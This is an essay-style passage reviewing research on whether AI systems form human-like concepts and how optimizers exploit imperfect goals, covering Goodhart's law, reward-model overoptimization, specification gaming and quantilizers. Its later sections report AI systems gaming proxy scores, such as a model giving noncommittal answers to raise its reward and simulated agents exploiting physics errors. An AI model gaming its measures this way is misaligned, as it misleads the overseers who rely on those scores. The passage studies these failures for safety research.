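Two learners could form different kinds even if they agreed on every comparison of the form "this is more like a diamond than that". Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple model, two common training methods put distances in the same order but give them different values. For example, one learner can place a second stone twice as far from a typical diamond as the first stone, while the other places it about one and a half times as far. If both drew the boundary of "diamond" at 1.7 times the first stone's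 distance, only the second learner would include the second stone.

Even if two networks had identical representations, that wouldn't settle what the representations are about. Suppose both networks group diamonds with very good imitations. The group might mean "diamond", so that both networks misclassify the imitations, or it might mean "diamond or good imitation", so that neither makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can't resolve it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but objects to calling reality the endpoint of that alignment, because reality isn't itself a representation.

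### Molecules, proteins and a simulated car

Wikipedia's pictures and captions both come from people, so similarities between models trained on them may reflect human interests. Models of matter are a better test. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of which were trained on molecules, materials or proteins. The input to some models was the positions of atoms in space, and the input to others was chemical formulas written as strings of letters.

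The two sorts of model placed small molecules in noticeably similar arrangements. Models that read protein sequences and models that used protein structures agreed nearly twice as well as the best such pairs for small molecules. Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were closer to the best model. This held for a measure of shared neighbours, and a measure of overall layout gave similar results for small molecules.

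Edamadaka and colleagues are cautious about how universal the shared representation is. On familiar materials, models with different designs but the same training data had more similar representations than models with the same design but different data. Nearly all the models performed badly on large molecules unlike anything in their training. Their representations still became more alike in overall layout because they all missed the same information, so agreement between learners can be a sign that they share the same gaps.

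These results are also limited because the models that used positions in space received a list of atoms, each already labelled with its element. Such models can show that learners who start with atoms arrive at similar ideas of a molecule, but not that a learner who started with quantum fields would arrive at atoms.

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, describes a small experiment with raw images of a simulated car in a valley. Researchers trained a network only to predict the next image after the car accelerated left or right. They never specified that cars have positions, but the network's representations of the images formed a curve on which neighbouring points corresponded to neighbouring positions. When the researchers moved the network's internal state along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up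 and down the hill.

This is direct evidence that prediction alone can produce a concept people also have. But position was nearly the only thing that changed in those pictures, so the network had few other ways to describe them. Goodfire also reports that a model of chemical marks on DNA contained a previously unknown class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. That model had formed a kind that people lacked but could recognise once they saw it.

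### Convergence without a single right answer

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, suggests that learners form similar concepts when they face similar pressures and similar data, much as different animals evolve similar bodies. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had quite different ancestors, but they look very similar because they all had to swim fast through water. The convergence of concepts may also depend on some feature the learners happen to share, as the shark's shape depends on a backbone. Squid also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look nothing like sharks.

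This view is weaker than Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the structure of the world supplies the concepts. The post predicts that aliens would share our arithmetic, our geometry and a rough idea of an object, because they live under the same physics. If they were about our size and acted in similar surroundings, they would probably also have concepts like "solid object", "container" and "tool". They would be likely to have "money" and "promise" mainly if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

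The post's main evidence comes from image classifiers, which usually agree with people about ordinary photographs. But changes that people barely notice can make a standard classifier label an apple as a toaster, so its concept of an apple differs from ours. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers to label the same picture consistently at several resolutions. Fooling these classifiers required changes that people understand, such as colouring an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. So to form a concept of an elephant close to the human one, the network needed both pictures from the internet and a constraint that made it treat large and small versions of a picture alike.

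One critic of the post replies that the important pressures are practically universal, since every agent needs to predict well and to save time and memory. If so, the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions. The classifiers are some evidence against the critic's view, because the standard ones also had to predict well with limited resources and still learned a different concept of an apple.

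Colour is a more favourable case. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are from how often they occur together, first in photographs and then in text. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive. But people wrote the text, and cameras record colour in a way that suits human eyes. A learner with a bee's eyes would have different data and might group flowers differently.

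### When any network matches any algorithm

A more direct way to look for a concept than comparing layouts is to change part of a network's internal state and see whether its behaviour changes as the concept predicts. For example, a language model that reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One possible algorithm stores only whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

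To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers choose a map that marks some part of its internal state as the stored fact. They run the network on two sentences, copy that part from one run into the other, and check the next word. If the word always changes as the algorithm predicts, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any network that solves a task then matches any algorithm that solves it. Their theorem also assumes that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, that different inputs always leave different internal states, that some internal state can produce each output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The match is possible because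 the map can do the computation itself, as the labels did when a rock ran a program for pain. If every sentence leaves its own trace, a complicated map can recover the sentence from the trace, work out the stored fact, and pick a state that makes the network print the required name.

Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A sufficiently complicated map passed the test every time. Such a map also matched the algorithm to models too small to learn the task. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the map will work on new sentences, but the researchers tested it on sentences they had held back from its training.

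Allowing only linear maps, which can rotate the network's internal state but not bend it, removes the problem. Under that limit, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. But some real concepts don't lie along straight lines. When Goodfire's researchers moved their network's state in a straight line from one position of the car to another, the picture became garbled or the car jumped to a different place. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between the extremes of linear maps, which would miss a concept like this, and unlimited maps, which find concepts that aren't there.

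In the experiments, as a model learned the task, simpler and simpler maps were enough to match it to the algorithm. This suggests that a claim to have found "pain" in a network means little unless we know how complicated the map was and whether the same search would have found pain in a random network.

### Electrons and human values

In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that he and Yudkowsky disagree about AI mainly because Yudkowsky expects AIs to think in concepts that don't translate into ours. Wentworth thought this view had about a 10 to 20% chance of being right. If it is right, he wrote, a 99% chance of disaster seems reasonable, because an AI could not represent the instructions people gave it.

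Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron inside an AI, since that concept helps predict the natural world. He expects less agreement about concepts that concern possible actions, and much less about reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on how the thinker's own mind works. For example, people judge whether something is "easy to understand" partly by the effort it takes, but an AI may have nothing like effort. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven methods works on them. He considers human values heavily reflective.

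Other participants tried to separate the kinds that depend on the thinker from those that don't. One listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" among those that don't. Someone objected that a Catholic priest and a lawyer may disagree about whether a couple were ever married. Another asked what makes values reflective, since one can describe what an animal values from the outside. The answer was that people care about their own feelings and about controlling their own futures, while a robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world cares about neither.

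The best reply to the forecast is that human values are also facts about the environment of any AI that deals with people. Knowing what people want helps predict what they will do. Even knowing what they only say they want helps, because they use those statements to understand themselves. An AI could therefore have an accurate concept of human values without sharing them, and researchers could try to find that concept. A sceptic answered that people's stated wishes and actual choices don't form a coherent whole, so an AI couldn't use either to work out what to do in circumstances far from ordinary life.

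This reply makes it unlikely that a capable AI would have no concept of human values at all. But a concept learned for prediction only needs to be as exact as the predictions require. For example, an AI can predict what people say about pain in octopuses without deciding whether those people are right.

Yudkowsky separately doubted whether training would make an AI pursue the right concept, even if the AI contained it. He thought this doubt might account for more of the disagreement. Wentworth shares it and doesn't rely on ordinary training to set an AI's goal. One method he mentions is to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and give it a new target, which again requires finding the concept first.

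The studies so far mainly concern the part of the forecast about electrons. Language models do use phrases like "easy to understand", but they learned them from people who feel effort. Models of proteins and materials avoid that problem, but their data contain no minds, so nothing in the data would lead them to form a concept of values. *An Ontology of Representations* similarly objects that current systems converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories present it. Huh and colleagues concede that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of mind are possible.

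A fairer test would be to train a model on recordings of people and animals without any text, then search it for something like pain or effort, using a simple map and a random network for comparison. Until someone does this, the agreement between human and machine concepts is most useful to someone writing a goal for an agent that also learns from human data and deals with familiar cases. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the concern that a machine's idea of goodness may be similar to ours only within that range. One commenter thinks our idea of goodness comes from being social primates, and that intelligent insects living in colonies might not share it.

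## What optimization does to an imperfect definition

Suppose a test for diamonds accepts every real diamond, and one in a million of the objects it accepts in ordinary life is counterfeit. An inspector who checked 10,000 accepted objects at random would have a 99% chance of finding no counterfeits. But an agent that wants as many accepted objects as possible doesn't choose objects at random.

Suppose also that a real diamond takes a gram of matter, a counterfeit takes a hundredth of a gram, and the agent has a tonne to work with:

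| What the agent builds | Objects the test accepts | Real diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Only real diamonds | 1 million | 1 million |
| Half the matter on each | 50.5 million | 500,000 |
| Only counterfeits | 100 million | 0 |

A maximizer chooses the last row and makes no diamonds. The rarity of counterfeits doesn't affect its choice. It would do the same if they were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, or if they took only 1% fewer resources to make than diamonds. If they took more, it would ignore them however common they were.

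When the goal is to make something, such as diamonds, false negatives do less damage than false positives, because an agent whose test missed a few real diamonds would still make the others. When the goal is to reduce something, such as pain, false negatives do more damage, because the agent can move pain into forms that the definition misses.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The usual summary of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens:

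| Form | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score | Choosing basketball players by height alone |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur where the measure and the goal no longer go together | A wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | Intervening breaks the link between the measure and the goal | A teacher who alters students' test scores |
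| Adversarial | Someone with other aims exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

The extremal form applies most directly to a physical definition. Whoever writes the definition can check it against familiar stones, but a maximizer may build arrangements of matter that have never existed.

The regressional form affects the agent's estimates. A function of the complete physical history contains no measurement noise, but the agent never sees that history and must estimate how much diamond each plan would produce. If its errors vary as much as the true yields do, and both follow a normal distribution, about half of the top-ranked plan's apparent advantage will be error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the basketball example, considers this the easiest form to beat, since the agent can use Bayes' theorem to work out how far to discount its estimates.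 Occasional enormous errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, the highest scores correspond to *lower* true values.

Causal failures can occur when a definition relies on an indicator, as when a definition identifies *E. coli* by structure but its author cares about lineage. Defining diamond by its bonds avoids this problem, because those bonds are what make it diamond. Adversarial failures require a second party, such as a factory that the agent pays for each accepted stone.

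### Goals that leave something out

A flawless definition of diamond can still ruin other things its author values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about such omissions. They describe the world by several attributes that a person values and give the agent a goal that mentions only some of them. They make these assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute, but every increase uses up some of a limited resource.
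- The agent's goal always rises with the attributes it mentions, and the agent eventually pushes it as high as it can go.
- For any level of welfare, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

However low a level of welfare we choose, the agent will end up at or below it if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Even in the best-scoring state above that level, the agent can still raise its score by reducing the omitted attribute slightly to increase one that counts. The state with the highest score must therefore be at or below the level.

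One of their examples is a system that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Welfare is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below 0, and the agent maximizes the first two:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Welfare |
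|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The early results would look encouraging. The theorem wouldn't apply to someone who wanted only diamonds, because their goal would leave out nothing they valued. But most people also value other people, whose bodies are about 18% carbon by mass, and that carbon could be made into diamonds.

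Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The agent could keep every unmentioned attribute constant, which is difficult if nobody has listed them, or a person could revise the goal at regular intervals. They prove that regular revisions can guarantee improvement if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. The agent must also leave the person free to make the revisions.

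### Measures learned from preferences

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, neural networks that researchers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example. A language model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If one draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the averages are:

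| Answers drawn | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing among four answers helps, because the bad one seldom turns up. Among a hundred it usually does, and it wins.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found the same rise and fall in real networks. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and defined the true score. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's answers against these imitations. In one test they drew up to 60,000 answers and kept the imitation's favourite. The true score followed the formula

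R = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and α and β depend on the imitation. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger imitations held up better. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

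*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar law fits training methods without a separate reward model, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same failure across current methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how much extra data helps, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and training imitations on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true score that optimization could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to that quantity, the 500-fold increase in data raises the gain by only about 40%. A plain logarithm, which also grows slowly, fits the smallest imitations almost as well.

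An imperfect measure doesn't always fail like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks everything correctly. The harm depends on whether the errors raise the scores of what optimization finds relative to the alternatives. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small experiment on legal questions, the reward depended on surface features of the answers. The model learned to give noncommittal answers, which raised its score without making it more accurate.

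### From learned measures to written definitions

The formulas from these experiments don't carry over to a definition written in physical terms. They describe reward models trained on comparisons, and d measures distance from a language model's usual answers, which has no obvious counterpart for an agent that arranges atoms. More training data can also improve a reward model, but a written definition stays wrong until someone notices the mistake.

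But written goals do fail in the same way. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, describes simulated creatures that evolved to move fast by growing large legs and falling over. Others gained free energy from errors in the simulator's physics. In Carey's own experiments, a car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish, and a robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over instead of walking. None of these cases involved a learned measure, and neither did the first glider formula, which accepted patterns that vanished one step later. The goals were crude, though, and Carey chose some of them because they could go wrong, so the cases show that written physical goals can fail but don't show how often careful ones would.

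Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that a very capable agent can safely pursue a fixed goal about outcomes only if the goal contains at least D/p bits of information about what its author wants. This holds for both learned and written goals. Here p is the highest average chance that such an agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If D is 2.3 bits and p is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits.

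The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, or at most that outcomes fall into known groups of equal value. It also assumes that whether an outcome is achievable is unrelated to its value. The first assumption is badly wrong for diamond, because one short formula ranks every possible history. The assumption is more plausible, though still extreme, for everything people want from the future.

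### Why diamond is hard to counterfeit

Defenders of physical goals can reply that a kind with sharp physical boundaries leaves little room for counterfeits. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond supports this reply. It counts the time carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others, so no atom can score more than one second for each second measured by a clock moving with it. Nearly every atom in a sizeable diamond already scores that much, so a counterfeit made from the same carbon can't score much more.

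Another material could still score as well as diamond. In lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form of carbon, each interior atom also has four carbon neighbours, so the agent would make whichever form was easier. Someone who wanted only ordinary cubic diamond could exclude lonsdaleite by specifying how the neighbours are arranged. All this assumes that the physics behind "carbon" and "bonded" is right.

The diamond definition works well because real diamond is already the most efficient way to satisfy it. Sharp boundaries alone don't explain this success, since the first glider formula had them too. Measures of experience may lack diamond's advantage. If integrated information theory is wrong, for instance, a lattice of logic gates could score high on its measure with very few resources and without having any experience.

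### Optimizing less

An agent could also stop short of maximizing its score. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for such an agent, called a quantilizer. The agent starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those people would be likely to take, ranks the actions by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

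A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one human plan in a million would produce counterfeits, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximizer always chooses it. The protection weakens as q shrinks, and disappears when q is one in a million. It also weakens over successive choices. After ten choices with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions could be up to 10 billion times as likely as they were in the base distribution.

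Carey shows that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on the score's errors being mainly overestimates, as they are with the counterfeit test. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilizers did better than full optimization by the intended standard, but they clearly beat plain imitation of people only in the walking task, and only with q = 0.01.

For diamonds, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do roughly as well as the best of a hundred human plans. It might run an excellent factory, and it would be unlikely to dismantle people for their carbon, since human plans rarely involve that. It would also make far less diamond than a maximizer could, which is fine if the goal is to make some diamonds but not if it is to make as many as possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some goal containing very little information about what people want still does some good if the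 agent optimizes it gently enough.

### Asking about unclear cases

Arbital's suggestion that an agent ask people about unclear cases works only if the agent can recognise those cases. The counterfeit passes the test for diamonds as easily as a real diamond does, so nothing would prompt the agent to ask. One solution is to give the agent several plausible definitions and have it ask when they give different answers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses a related idea, training agents against a set of plausible measures instead of a single one.

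This would work well for diamond. A definition that counts bonds and one that requires a cubic crystal classify lonsdaleite differently, and the author could decide in a minute whether it counts as diamond. The same answer would apply to every copy of a design, so rejecting one design would prevent all 100 million counterfeits in the example.

However, a maximizer would then turn to the next easiest design to make, so the number of questions it has to ask depends on how many designs are easier to make than the real thing. Marklund and colleagues note that designers can usually fix a failure once they find it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Diamond has few close substitutes, and chemists can recognise them, but pain in unfamiliar creatures could have a great many, and the people the agent asked might not know the answers.
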